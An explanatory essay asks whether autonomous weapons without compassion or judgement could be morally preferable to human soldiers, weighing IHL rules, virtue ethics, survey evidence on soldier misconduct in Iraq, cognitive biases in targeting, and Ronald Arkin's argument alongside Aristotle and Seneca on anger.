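# Can machines without compassion or moral judgement be morally preferable to human soldiers?

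## What exactly is being compared, and what does morally preferable mean?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Armies have long used a few such weapons against incoming missiles and enemy radars, and reports from Libya and Ukraine now describe more versatile ones. Autonomous weapons feel no fear, anger, hatred or pity. The roboticist Ronald Arkin concluded that such machines could one day fight more humanely than people do. His opponents answer that compassion and judgement are part of what makes a decision to kill moral, so a machine without them is no improvement even if it makes fewer mistakes. The two sides often mean different things by "better".

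At dusk, a man stands at the edge of a village, two hundred metres from an army post that fighters attacked the night before. He has something long over his shoulder. He may be a fighter with a rifle, a farmer with a hoe, or a farmer with a rifle, since in many rural places men who have no part in any war carry guns.

In one version, a soldier watches the man through a rifle sight. The soldier has been awake for twenty hours, and last night's attack killed a friend. He is frightened and angry, but he notices the man walking slowly along an irrigation ditch and stooping to lift a sluice board. In the other version, the soldier is asleep and a small armed drone circles over the fields. An officer launched it an hour ago, after entering a search area and a description of what to attack: adults carrying long weapons near the post. The drone's camera picks up the man, and its software scores how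 well the image fits the description. If the score passes a threshold, the drone dives at him.

### The weapon

The drone fits most definitions of an autonomous weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains in *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* that such a weapon strikes when sensor information matches a general "target profile", so the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the attack. States negotiating in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty, agreed on similar wording in September 2026. Their text covers any combination of weapons and technical components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal result and without intervention by a human operator. Aurel Sari warns in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: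 Talk!, 2026) that the word "capable" makes the category very broad, perhaps broad enough to include any sensor that might feed information to such a weapon. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair of the talks called the wording only a working characterization.

The drone still belongs to the category even though the officer described the target. An earlier draft, the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), stated this explicitly.

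The Pentagon's definition of autonomous weapons, reproduced in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), includes "operator-supervised" weapons, which attack on their own but which an operator can override. With an unsupervised weapon, nobody can intervene after launch. Both kinds differ from a semi-autonomous weapon, which attacks only the targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

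Whether a person or a machine decides to attack can depend as much on orders as on hardware. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. It can complete a whole mission while an operator only watches, but according to the chief executive in 2023, the operator still made the final decision on every attack. The contrast between machine and soldier is sharpest when nobody is watching. If a sergeant in the village case watches the drone's video with a thumb on the abort key, a person still sees the man at the ditch, and the question becomes whether a few seconds of watching count as judgement.

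Present autonomous weapons fall between mines and moral agents. A mine goes off when a weight presses on it, regardless of whose weight it is. A moral agent can act for moral reasons and answer for what it does, and nothing in the published descriptions of these weapons suggests either capacity. Israel's Harpy drone could find and destroy radar emitters in the early 1990s. According to Just Security, Russia's V2U reportedly uses AI to perceive, select and attack targets without an operator. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* summarises a New York Times investigation which found that operators had steered the drone to the station and that its software then selected the specific target, apparently some propane tanks. A mine could not have selected the tanks, but nothing in that account suggests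 that the software took account of the people near them.

Kevin Jon Heller argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that autonomous weapons don't decide to kill. They carry out targeting rules that people have given them, so the decision to kill is made by whoever determined which kinds of people and objects the weapon would attack. His argument is useful because it clarifies what the village case compares. The soldier decides whether to kill a particular man. The officer decided an hour earlier that anyone who fit a description could be killed, and the software then classified this man as fitting it, so nobody decided to kill him in particular. "The machine's decision" is shorthand for a human choice about a class of people followed by an automatic sorting of individuals.

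### The law that binds both

International humanitarian law (IHL) limits how people may fight wars, whoever started them. It already governs the use of autonomous weapons (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026), although states have not agreed on any special rules for them. Much of the moral argument depends on a few IHL terms.

Distinction is the rule that attackers may aim only at combatants and military objects, not at civilians. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to treat that person as one. So even a clear view of a rifle would not be enough to establish that the man at the ditch is a lawful target.

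Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. Suppose the man is a fighter, and two children are drawing water a few steps away. Besides identifying him correctly, someone has to weigh the children's lives against the value of stopping one fighter this evening, and the law provides no common unit for measuring the two.

A person is hors de combat when surrender, capture, wounds or sickness has put him out of the fight, and from then on nobody may attack him. If a shot leaves a fighter helpless, shooting him again is a crime. A helpless man can be very hard to tell from one lying in wait, for a soldier as well as for a sensor.

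Obeying these rules is the minimum we can ask of a soldier or a weapon, and it does not determine which of two lawful ways of fighting is morally better. The diplomats have not tried to settle that question. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), negotiators removed the reference to ethical considerations from the September text during the final bargaining, in which Russia and the United States were among those pressing for changes. A News reports that a review conference in November then agreed to continue work for another two years.

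### Compassion and what it is easily confused with

The soldier might hold his fire for any of several reasons that people often don't distinguish in ordinary speech. Compassion is wanting to relieve or spare someone because their suffering or vulnerability moves you. Empathy is feeling what another person feels, and it doesn't always lead to compassion. A soldier who feels the man's terror may look away, or shoot to get the moment over with. Compassion doesn't require empathy either, since a medic can feel it for an unconscious man, who feels nothing.

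Mercy means sparing someone it would be permissible to harm. The soldier can show mercy to the figure only if the figure is a fighter, because a farmer already has a right not to be shot. Legal restraint means holding fire because the law or an order requires it, regardless of what the soldier feels.

A machine can imitate some of these better than others. Engineers can at least try to build in legal restraint by writing rules that block an attack. They could even program a weapon to spare people it could lawfully kill, such as armed men walking away from the post, and those men would survive just as they would if a soldier had pitied them. Any mercy in this would come from the people who wrote the instruction. To feel compassion is to be moved, and there is no evidence that present weapons are moved by anything.

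### Virtue ethics in outline

The farmer who survives may not care what the soldier felt, but those who think it matters often draw on virtue ethics. Anthony Lang (2023), in *Regulating Weapons*, divides ethical thinking about international affairs into approaches based on rules, approaches based on consequences, and virtue ethics, which is based on the character of those who act. Its best-known source is Aristotle, in the fourth century BC. His word for virtue, *arete*, also means excellence. An excellent carpenter makes excellent things out of wood, and Aristotle wanted to know what makes someone excellent as a human being. He looked for the answer in thinking and living in communities, which he believed set humans apart from other animals.

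A virtue, such as courage or justice, is a settled disposition to perceive, feel and act well, so one brave act does not make a person brave. People acquire virtues through practice and upbringing, and Lang quotes Aristotle's view that upbringing rarely succeeds without the support of good laws.

Virtues need to be directed by what Aristotle called practical wisdom, the trained capacity to judge rightly what a particular situation calls for. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he says that young people can become good mathematicians but hardly ever practically wise, because practical wisdom deals with particulars, which are learned from experience. In the village case, practical wisdom helps a soldier interpret the sluice board. A soldier who grew up on a farm may see at once what the man is doing, even though the rules of engagement don't mention irrigation.

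Aristotle also held that a good person has the right feelings as well as the right conduct. Such a person feels fear, anger and pity at the right times, towards the right people and to the right degree. He counted it a fault never to be angry at what deserves anger. He ranked the good person above the self-controlled one, who does the right thing while wanting to do the wrong one. Two soldiers might both let the farmer live, one because he fears a court martial, though he longs to avenge his friend on any villager, and the other because he sees a man at work and has no wish to hurt him. For Aristotle, the second soldier is the better man, even though the outcome is the same. By this standard, removing fear and rage is not enough to produce a good decider, because a drone that lacks the angry soldier's vices also lacks the means of being virtuous.

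It is not entirely clear how much this counts against a weapon, because virtue ethics developed as a way of assessing people, and a drone lacks virtue just as a rifle does. The objection also depends on the premise that a killing ought to come from somebody's judgement of the person killed. Lang observes that many of the strongest criticisms of autonomous weapons come from virtue ethics and related traditions, and suggests that this may be because the weapons are easier to defend in terms of rules and consequences. He also admits that virtue ethics can encourage the idea that good people need not feel bound by rules, which would be a bad lesson for frightened, armed soldiers.

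### Three senses of "morally preferable"

One meaning of "morally preferable" is that machines would wrongly kill or injure fewer people than human soldiers would. The comparison is fair only if both do the same military job, because a weapon that never fired would harm no one.

**A better decision by a better decider.** This sense concerns how the choice was made: whether anyone paid attention to the man, saw what mattered and weighed it. Some philosophers add that a killing is right only if the killer acts for the right reasons. A soldier who looks carefully, waits as long as he can and kills a farmer through an honest mistake has still decided well.

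**A better practice for the people killed and the people who serve.** A way of fighting is a practice that people live and work in for years. One can judge it by whether it treats the people killed with respect, and by what it does to those who serve. They may come home with moral injury, which is lasting damage from doing or failing to prevent what they believe to be wrong. They may also lose their moral skill because they no longer make hard decisions.

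Some invented figures show how machines can be preferable in one of these senses but not in another. Suppose the scene at the ditch happens a thousand times, 900 times with a farmer and 100 times with a fighter. Soldiers shoot 80 of the fighters and 45 of the farmers. Drones also shoot 80 fighters, but only 9 farmers. Judged by wrongful deaths, the drones are clearly preferable, with 36 fewer.

We can also compare the quality of the decisions. The soldiers left 855 farmers alone, often because a person looked and saw a farmer, whereas the drones left 891 alone because each one's score fell below a threshold. If it matters that someone should judge the individual before killing him, the drones' decisions are worse, however low their error rate falls. But the soldiers didn't always judge well. Some of the 45 farmers they killed died because an exhausted man wanted revenge, which is a bad decision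 by any standard. Heller complains that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised soldier who perceives accurately and keeps his temper. The complaint has force here, because only soldiers who judge well are preferable to the drones in this sense.

As a practice, using the drones could be better or worse than using soldiers. The drones spare the soldiers the memory of 45 dead farmers. But the villagers must live under a weapon that nobody can call out an explanation to, and a generation of soldiers will never have had to make the choice. If the drones killed 60 farmers, they would do worse than the soldiers on the number of deaths but would still spare them that memory.

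Someone who rejects the drones may be claiming that no real machine would keep deaths to 9, an empirical claim that better sensors might one day refute. He may instead believe that saving 36 lives does not settle the matter, in which case better sensors would not answer his objection. Heller also distinguishes objections that rest on consequences from those that would stand even if the weapons produced the best possible outcomes. One can also hold that the absence of compassion is a pro tanto reason against the drone, a reason that always counts but that others can outweigh, and still choose the drone to save the 36.

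A separate complaint is that nobody may be answerable for what a machine does. Just Security describes a commander who sends a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation. The formation scatters before the swarm arrives, and the drones go looking for single tanks. If they then attack unlawfully, it is unclear whether the commander is responsible. Heller thinks that critics greatly overstate such gaps. This dispute is about who must answer for a killing after it has happened. A law that made the officer in the village case criminally liable for every farmer the drone kills would close the gap without making the drone any more compassionate. Accountability can also be missing when a soldier is careful and compassionate, if his army never investigates anyone.

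## How often and why do human soldiers do wrong?

The 45 dead farmers in the village case are fictional. Nobody has a reliable count of how often real soldiers kill people they have no right to kill. The closest evidence, from surveys of American troops in Iraq, mostly concerns lesser wrongs.

### What American troops in Iraq reported

Between August and October 2006, a team of US Army mental health specialists gave anonymous questionnaires to 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq. Commanders had asked the team to cover battlefield ethics for the first time, according to *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007). The U.S. Army Office of the Surgeon General reported the results in *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006).

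About 10% of the troops surveyed reported mistreating noncombatants by unnecessarily hitting or kicking someone, or by unnecessarily damaging or destroying Iraqi property. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that "All noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect," a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*. Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* adds that 17% of the troops surveyed thought they should treat all noncombatants as insurgents, and that 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person.

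A soldier who did not agree that all noncombatants deserve respect may still have thought that some do. He may have chosen a neutral answer, or been thinking of villagers he believed had hidden a bomb.

The percentages also vary between reports. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) gives the 2006 answers for soldiers alone: 13% had needlessly damaged property, 6% had needlessly hit or kicked someone, and 37% had insulted or cursed noncombatants to their faces. These figures are hard to reconcile with a total of about 10% for damage and blows together. Arkin puts the share of soldiers who would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person at 55%, while Warner and colleagues put it at 44%. The differences may come from how analysts adjusted the answers or counted blanks, and they are a reason not to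 rely on any exact figure.

The U.S. Army Office of the Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) V Operation Iraqi Freedom 06-08* (2008), which reports a repeat of the survey a year later, acknowledges that nobody had validated the ethics questions and that the samples were not random, because local leaders and medical staff had chosen who took part. Both surveys also concentrated on the companies that do most of the fighting, so their results don't describe the whole force in Iraq, let alone other armies or other wars. Some soldiers will have kept quiet about what they did, and the words "when it was not necessary" left soldiers to judge whether their own violence was necessary. Above all, the published figures on soldiers' own conduct cover insults, blows and damaged property, but not killings.

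The surveys are better evidence of which soldiers misbehave than of how many do. Troops with high levels of anger, heavy combat exposure or signs of a mental health problem were nearly twice as likely to report mistreating noncombatants as those without. Troops who had lost a team member also reported more violations. The percentages for soldiers hardly changed in 2007, when 34% reported insulting noncombatants, 14% damaging property needlessly and 6% hitting noncombatants needlessly.

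Later researchers tried to separate these factors. In a survey of one brigade, Warner and colleagues found that soldiers who screened positive for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) had about four times the odds of mistreating noncombatants. After the researchers adjusted for combat experience and other differences, PTSD was no longer linked to mistreatment, but combat experience still was. Each extra point on a 45-point scale of combat experiences went with about 7% higher odds of mistreatment, so ten extra points went with nearly double the odds.

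*Unethical battlefield conduct reported by soldiers serving in the Iraq War* (Wilk, Bliese and colleagues, 2013) also found that PTSD mattered little. On a standardised measure where zero means no independent link with unethical conduct, aggression scored 0.30, witnessing atrocities 0.14, fighting 0.13 and PTSD 0.04. Aggression probably explains less than its score suggests, since kicking a civilian is itself an aggressive act. But the two studies count against the common picture of the war criminal as a psychiatric casualty, and suggest that ordinary soldiers who have seen a great deal of fighting are the larger problem.

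### Cruelty and revenge

Soldiers may wrong people because they mean to be cruel, mistake a civilian for a fighter, reason badly under stress, or do what their superiors want. Several of these causes can contribute to one killing, but they have different remedies. For example, a better rifle sight would not have stopped a soldier who took revenge by shooting a man he knew was a farmer.

Arkin collects explanations of war crimes from military lawyers and historians. Heavy losses create a wish for revenge, and a high turnover of officers weakens the leadership that might restrain it. Soldiers give the enemy derogatory names. They may be very young, badly trained or frustrated by an enemy they can't find, and some enjoy the power of killing. Arkin also cites a study of Vietnam veterans which reported that all the men in heavy combat, a third of those in moderate combat and 8% of those in light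 combat had seen atrocities or had committed or abetted the murder of noncombatants. Because the study counted witnesses together with perpetrators, these figures don't show how many of the men took part in murder.

Soldiers also abuse people away from combat. By June 2004, the Department of the Army Inspector General had reviewed 94 alleged incidents of detainee abuse and found that 45 had occurred at the point of capture, where conditions are most uncertain and dangerous. About half had not occurred there, and fear and confusion are a poor excuse for beating detainees who are already confined.

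### Killing the wrong person

A soldier can intend to obey the rule of distinction and still get the facts wrong. Larry Lewis, an American analyst of civilian casualties, attributes about 50% of civilian deaths in the campaigns he studied to misidentification, and the legal scholar Gregory McNeal puts the share at about 70%. Both estimates concern American operations and can include only deaths that somebody recorded and explained. We can learn little from them about attacks such as the shelling of a city, where gunners don't try to identify individuals. They also don't measure how often soldiers make mistakes, since an army that killed ten civilians in a year and one that killed ten thousand could both trace 70% of the deaths to misidentification.

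Even so, if the estimates are roughly right, a large part of the harm that careful armies do to civilians comes from people who thought they were attacking a lawful target. In 2021, an American drone strike on a car in Afghanistan killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military expected the Islamic State to mount a suicide attack from the same place with a car of that make and model. Heller recounts that the operators disregarded signs that this expectation was wrong, including people moving about the compound in unexpected ways. The Air Force general who investigated the strike blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to discount the rest. The car posed no risk to the operators, so people can make such mistakes even when they are not in physical danger.

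The legal scholar Peter Margulies, whom Heller cites, gives a similar explanation for the 2015 American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan. The attackers mistook the hospital for a Taliban base and treated its arches as confirmation, because a nearby Taliban base had similar arches. On Margulies's account, the arches were no evidence either way, because buildings all over the region have them. This mistake also involved base-rate neglect, which means ignoring how common a feature is.

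Experiments suggest that some errors begin earlier, when a person first looks at an object. Jessica Witt and James Brockmole showed students pictures of men and asked them to say quickly whether each man held a gun or something harmless. Students holding a gun themselves saw guns more often than students holding a ball. In another experiment, American military cadets had to decide whether to shoot men who held weapons or objects such as drills. They mistook tools for weapons more often after seeing pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional dress.

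The soldier at the village is holding a rifle and has just lost a friend to local fighters. Both facts make him more likely to see a rifle if the man at the ditch is holding a hoe.

### The Vincennes and the limits of judgement under stress

In July 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian passenger jet over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew were fighting Iranian gunboats, and the captain suspected that the approaching aircraft was hostile. The ship's radar recorded the airliner climbing, but men in the control room reported that it was descending towards them. According to a study that Heller cites, crew members said more than once before the ship fired that the aircraft might be civilian.

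Psychologists call this kind of error scenario fulfilment. People under stress form an expectation of what is happening, fit new information into it, and neglect or distort whatever contradicts it, until they have in effect stopped considering alternatives. Arkin uses the case to argue that robots need not make the same mistake. The case matters for judging human soldiers because the mistake didn't require anyone on the ship to be cruel, and the crew made it despite already having the correct information about the aircraft's height.

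Heller gathers decades of research to show that such failures are ordinary. He first distinguishes quick, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate reasoning. Psychologists believe that people make almost 95% of their decisions the quick way, and Heller thinks the share is probably higher in combat. Quick thinking relies on rules of thumb, which save time but go wrong in predictable ways. One example is availability bias, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. A soldier who has survived an ambush by a man in civilian robes will overestimate the chance that the next man in robes means to ambush him.

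Anchoring is the tendency to rely too heavily on whatever one learns first. Researchers showed operators of the Patriot air defence system aircraft that each behaved partly like a friend and partly like an enemy. When an aircraft showed the misleading signs early, the operators were more likely to rely on them and make the wrong decision about whether to attack.

Fatigue also impairs soldiers' judgement. In one line of research, performance on a task involving decisions and short-term memory fell by 25% for every day without sleep. Another study found that soldiers were 16% more likely to shoot at the wrong target after 49 minutes of demanding mental work. Even a soldier who has picked the right target may miss it, and in a crowded street the shot may hit a bystander. When the Army tested 2,000 soldiers in a simulation close to combat, a quarter fell short of the lowest qualifying standard,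 23 hits out of 40.

Fear makes mistakes more likely. Experienced infantrymen shot 20 to 40% less accurately when they were very anxious. In an experiment with police officers, anxiety almost doubled the rate of wrong decisions, to nearly 20%, which the researchers took to mean that officers shot a surrendering suspect in one case out of five. Angry people pay less attention to new information and may blame people who did not cause their anger. Soldiers also decide in groups, and members of a close group under threat tend to seek agreement instead of testing whether the group is right.

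Heller makes a strong case that these weaknesses exist, but how large they are in war is much less certain. The experimenters chose ambiguous pictures, allowed very little time and counted the errors. This is a sensible way to detect a bias, but we can learn little from it about how often a patrol shoots the wrong man. Some of the subjects were students or police officers rather than soldiers. Quick thinking can also be right, especially when it draws on relevant experience, as when the soldier who grew up on a farm recognises the sluice board.

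### Orders and policy

Soldiers can also do wrong by obeying orders. In a Norwegian study that Heller describes, 59% of severely sleep-deprived military cadets were willing to follow an order to shoot at people whom nobody had positively identified as combatants. This is alarming, though about four in ten were unwilling despite their exhaustion.

Sometimes soldiers do wrong by following clear orders that serve a criminal policy. Arkin draws on the humanitarian scholar Hugo Slim, who lists reasons why people kill civilians in war. Several are deliberate strategies, such as ethnic cleansing, punishing a population to force its obedience, and killing people who might later become fighters. The fault lies first with the people who chose the strategy. Making soldiers calmer would not remove that fault, and might make them carry out the strategy more efficiently.

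Perhaps more often, superiors create pressure or leave a rule vague. Arkin mentions demands for a high count of enemy dead, which reward soldiers for counting a corpse as a fighter's. In the 2006 survey, a third of the Marines and over a quarter of the soldiers did not agree that their officers and sergeants had made it clear that they should not mistreat noncombatants. Just under 10% said their unit modified the rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may use force) to accomplish the mission.

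In the survey, 41% of soldiers and 44% of Marines would have allowed torture to save a comrade's life. The campaign group Human Rights First blamed the Bush administration, arguing that years of official equivocation about what counts as torture had encouraged the belief that cruelty was acceptable. The survey cannot be used to test this, because the team asked no comparable questions before the administration's policy began. Gale Pollock, then the acting Army Surgeon General, attributed the troops' views to seeing their friends injured, and both explanations could easily be true.

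### Did most riflemen refuse to fire?

The American military historian S.L.A. Marshall famously claimed in 1947 that only about 15% of the men in a typical Second World War engagement had fired at the enemy, although 80% had the opportunity. If he was right, most soldiers had almost the opposite problem, because they were so reluctant to kill that they did not fire even at armed opponents who were trying to kill them.

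Both sides in the debate over autonomous weapons can use the figure. In his account of human failings, Arkin repeats it without criticism as a sign that soldiers lacked an "offensive spirit". An opponent of these weapons can reply that reluctance to shoot a stranger is one of the better human traits, and that machines would remove it from war.

Neither side should rely much on Marshall's 15% figure, which may have been little more than a guess. Marshall claimed to have based it on group interviews held soon after the fighting. The historian Roger Spiller examined the evidence in the 1980s and found no sign that Marshall had collected statistics on who fired. An officer who had accompanied Marshall to interviews couldn't remember him asking who had fired.

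Arkin also cites a study of the Korean War which found that half of the pilots of F-86 fighter jets never fired their guns. He adds that fewer than 1% of American fighter pilots in the Second World War accounted for 30 to 40% of the enemy aircraft shot down. But a pilot may never fire because he never gets behind an enemy plane. Even with a sound count of who fired, we would not know whether the others were merciful, terrified, or unable to see anyone to shoot at.

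### Can training change conduct?

Late in 2007, after the second survey had shown no improvement, an American general in Iraq ordered ethics training for everyone under his command. Warner and colleagues assessed the programme in one brigade of about 3,500 soldiers. A psychiatrist led its design, with help from legal, medical and personnel staff and a chaplain. Each session lasted 60 to 90 minutes. Senior leaders taught the leaders directly below them, and so on down the ranks, until every soldier had taken part in a small group with the people he fought beside. The groups watched short scenes from war films, such as the village search in *Platoon*, and discussed what the soldiers in them should have done and how this applied to their own patrols.

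The researchers compared anonymous answers from 397 soldiers surveyed before the training with those of 421 soldiers surveyed three to four months after it.

| What soldiers reported | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed noncombatants | 29.7% | 20.7% |
| Needlessly damaged or destroyed property | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Needlessly hit or kicked a noncombatant | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| Saw a unit member mistreat a noncombatant | 8.6% | 2.9% |
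| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person | 41.6% | 64.4% |
| Would allow torture to save a soldier's life | 38.8% | 27.3% |

The fall in hitting and kicking was small enough to be due to chance, and there was no clear change in how many soldiers said their unit ignored the rules of engagement. The other changes in the table are probably too large to be due to chance. They are also impressive because the second group had experienced more of several kinds of combat, which normally goes with worse conduct.

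The study had no untrained brigade for comparison, so something else may have caused part of the improvement. Warner and colleagues argue that soldiers' conduct tends to get worse as a deployment goes on. But the U.S. Army Office of the Surgeon General reported in 2008 that unethical behaviour, after rising for much of a deployment, improved in its last four months. The second group answered about eleven months into a fifteen-month deployment, close to the start of those four months. The soldiers may also have learned from the training which answers their leaders wanted, though anonymity and the delay before the second survey make this less likely. The training probably helped, but nobody can say with much confidence by how much.

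The ICRC's *Roots of Restraint in War* (2018), a study of how state armies and other armed groups come to limit their violence, reached a compatible conclusion in a different way. It found that teaching soldiers the law has more effect when the law is tied to values they already hold, so that a soldier refrains from an abuse because he believes people like him don't do such things. This fits Aristotle's view of how people acquire virtues. It also helps explain why a discussion led by a sergeant might work better than a lecture, since the sergeant strongly influences what the unit considers normal.

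Heller is far more pessimistic about training, and his evidence seems at first to contradict these results. Canadian and American military researchers found no dependable way to rid soldiers of cognitive biases. Warning people about the biases did not reliably help, and considering the opposite conclusion takes time soldiers don't have in a firefight. In a simulation of naval air defence, officers with long experience showed the same biases as trainees.

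The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the researchers were trying to change different things. Warner and colleagues measured how soldiers treated people. A soldier usually knows when he is cursing at someone or smashing a door for no reason, and leaders can make such conduct unacceptable. But a soldier who mistakes a hoe for a rifle doesn't know he is wrong, so good will can't help him correct the mistake at that moment. The Iraq programme included a film scene about deciding whether a child was a fighter, but the researchers did not test whether soldiers got better at making that judgement.

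Thompson and Jetly propose adding ethical problems to demanding field exercises, so that soldiers practise solving them under pressure instead of only discussing them in a classroom. This seems better suited to the problem than film clips. No one has yet shown whether it would reduce the number of people shot by mistake, and even a successful programme would have to be repeated as new recruits arrived.

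## Would fighting without fear, anger and hatred be more humane?

While ethics training tries to improve soldiers, Ronald Arkin would give some of the fighting to machines that have no fear or anger. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he calls "simply being human" the weakest point in the kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

### Arkin's argument

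His case has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Soldiers break the law of war at a substantial rate, even after training.
2. Much of this comes from fear, anger, the wish for revenge and the need to protect themselves.
3. Engineers can build weapons that have none of these.
4. So autonomous weapons could come to obey the law of war better than soldiers do, though not perfectly.

The surveys from Iraq support the first premise for lesser wrongs but not for killings. The second premise is true of revenge and many panicked shots, but some misidentifications happen when calm people misread a screen. The third is hard to deny for present weapons.

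Even if all three are true, the conclusion needs another premise, that the machines' own faults would not cancel the gain. Suppose that the soldiers in the village example shot 20 of their 45 victims out of fear, anger or revenge, and the other 25 by honest mistake. A drone that made as many mistakes as the soldiers would kill 25 farmers, but one that made twice as many would kill 50, five more than the soldiers did. The drone would kill fewer farmers than the soldiers only if it made fewer than 1.8 times as many mistakes.

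Arkin acknowledges that engineers still have "profound" problems to solve, including how a machine can tell fighters from civilians and recognise people who are hors de combat. He expects them to succeed, "but not soon and not easily". If they do, he thinks there may even be a moral duty to use the weapons, and he compares this with Human Rights Watch's view that armies attacking in cities ought to use precision-guided munitions. By "more ethical" he means that the machines would comply better with the law and so kill fewer civilians. He doesn't claim that they would be moral agents, and he holds that a human must always bear responsibility for their use.

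In *Counterpoint*, Arkin also limits his claim to specialised missions, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding a perimeter in a demilitarised zone, and to high-intensity wars between states. On such missions a machine would need only what he calls bounded morality, which means keeping to moral standards in the situations it was designed for. In *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how*, Arkin (2020) adds that the machines should work with soldiers, not replace them. He supports a moratorium on the machines until they are shown to be safe and effective, and a ban if they turn out not to reduce harm to civilians.

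These limits make the argument more plausible, but they also weaken its link to the evidence. The Iraq surveys, and much of what Arkin takes from Vietnam, describe soldiers fighting insurgents who lived among civilians. In such wars, troops grow frustrated with an enemy they can't find. Arkin himself doesn't expect the machines to be ready for this kind of war any time soon. A tank battle in open country suits them much better, but fewer civilians are at risk there from angry soldiers. Human failings give the most reason to replace soldiers in places like the village at dusk, where the machines would be least able to cope.

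### The six reasons

Arkin gives six reasons for expecting machines to do better. Only some of them have to do with emotion.

| Arkin's reason | What the advantage depends on |
|---|---|
| A robot can hold its fire when unsure, because it need not protect itself | Willingness to lose the machine |
| It will have better sensors than people have | Hardware |
| It has no fear, anger or frustration to cloud its judgement | Absence of emotion |
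| It need not fit new facts into an expected story, as the crew of the Vincennes did | Absence of stress, and the design of the software |
| It can combine more information from more sources, faster | Speed |
| It can watch all sides and report abuses | Recording, and absence of loyalty to comrades |

Being expendable is probably the best of these advantages. The soldier in the village has to weigh the chance that the man is a farmer against the chance of being shot himself, while an officer can send a robot closer for a better look, risking only the robot. But a remote-controlled robot has the same advantage, since its operator is in no danger either. The drone over the fields gains little from being expendable, because it destroys itself in every attack, whoever the man is. It will spare a doubtful target only if the officer has set a high threshold for attacking, and he may prefer a low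 one to protect the thirty soldiers asleep at the post. Concern for one's troops is more respectable than fear for oneself, but it can also lead to the farmer's death.

Better sensors can help human soldiers as well as machines. Arkin mentions radar that penetrates walls, and a soldier could read its display before deciding whether to shoot. Speed matters a great deal when a missile is seconds away from a ship, but it hardly matters at the ditch, where nobody has to decide within half a second. Arkin quotes a military writer who expects future weapons to be too fast and too numerous for humans to direct. If that is right, it explains why commanders will hand decisions to machines, but it is no reason to think the machines will decide well.

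A robot that reports abuses would address a real problem, since about half of the troops in the 2006 survey would not commit to reporting a comrade. A robot would have no friendships to stop it from reporting. But it would not need a gun to do this, and an unarmed camera on every patrol would do most of the same good.

The remaining reasons concern emotion and stress. Stress led the crew of the Vincennes to ignore good data. It would not do this to a drone, but the drone's software might never use such data in the first place. If nobody has trained the software to recognize a sluice board, a man stooping to lift one adds nothing to its score. To the man in the ditch, the result would look much like a frightened soldier's mistake. Arkin's shorter 2020 list leaves out the reason about stress and ignored data.

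So most of the benefits do not require a weapon that selects its own targets. A rested operator at a safe distance, with good sensors and a recording that others can check, would provide several of them. Arkin's concern about distance is an answer to this alternative. He cites the historian Joanna Bourke on how technology lets combatants distance themselves emotionally from their victims, and the psychologist Dave Grossman on how people who kill at long range can pretend they are not killing human beings and feel no regret. Arkin calls this "numbed killing" and expects it to make atrocities harder to reduce.

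It is consistent to see a lack of feeling as a danger in a drone operator and a benefit in a robot if regret is useful mainly as a check on bad motives, since a robot has none. But the people who choose the robot's targets do have motives, and they are further from the killing than any drone operator.

### Aristotle and Seneca on anger

Philosophers disagreed about whether a good soldier needs anger long before machines could fight without it. Aristotle, in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, places good temper between irascibility and a deficiency of anger. The good-tempered man gets angry only when and as he should, and leans towards too little anger because he isn't vengeful and tends to make allowances. But Aristotle says that a man who never gets angry seems not to feel things or be pained by them, and he thinks it slavish to put up with insults to one's friends. He adds that it is hard to say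 how much anger is too much, because that depends on the particular facts and on perception.

The best military example of good anger is probably a soldier who sees his comrades kicking a prisoner. Anger on the prisoner's behalf can make him step in, even though he may lose his friends, whereas a soldier who felt nothing might not intervene.

The Roman philosopher Seneca, in *To Novatus on Anger*, thought that soldiers and everyone else would do better without anger. He was a Stoic, and the Stoics taught that a wise person is free of such passions. He reports Aristotle's view that no battle can be won without anger, but that anger must serve as a common soldier and not as the leader. Seneca replies that anger which obeys reason is no longer anger, because wilfulness is what makes it anger, and that anger which disobeys is as useless as a soldier who ignores the signal to retreat. He thinks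 it is easier to keep anger out than to control it once it is in, and he compares an angry man to someone who has gone over a precipice and can no longer stop.

*On Anger*, another translation of the essay, includes Seneca's military examples. He says that gladiators defend themselves by skill but leave themselves open when they are angry, and that a hunter kills beasts without anger. He thought the Germans the bravest of peoples, but said their temper let less warlike troops cut them down.

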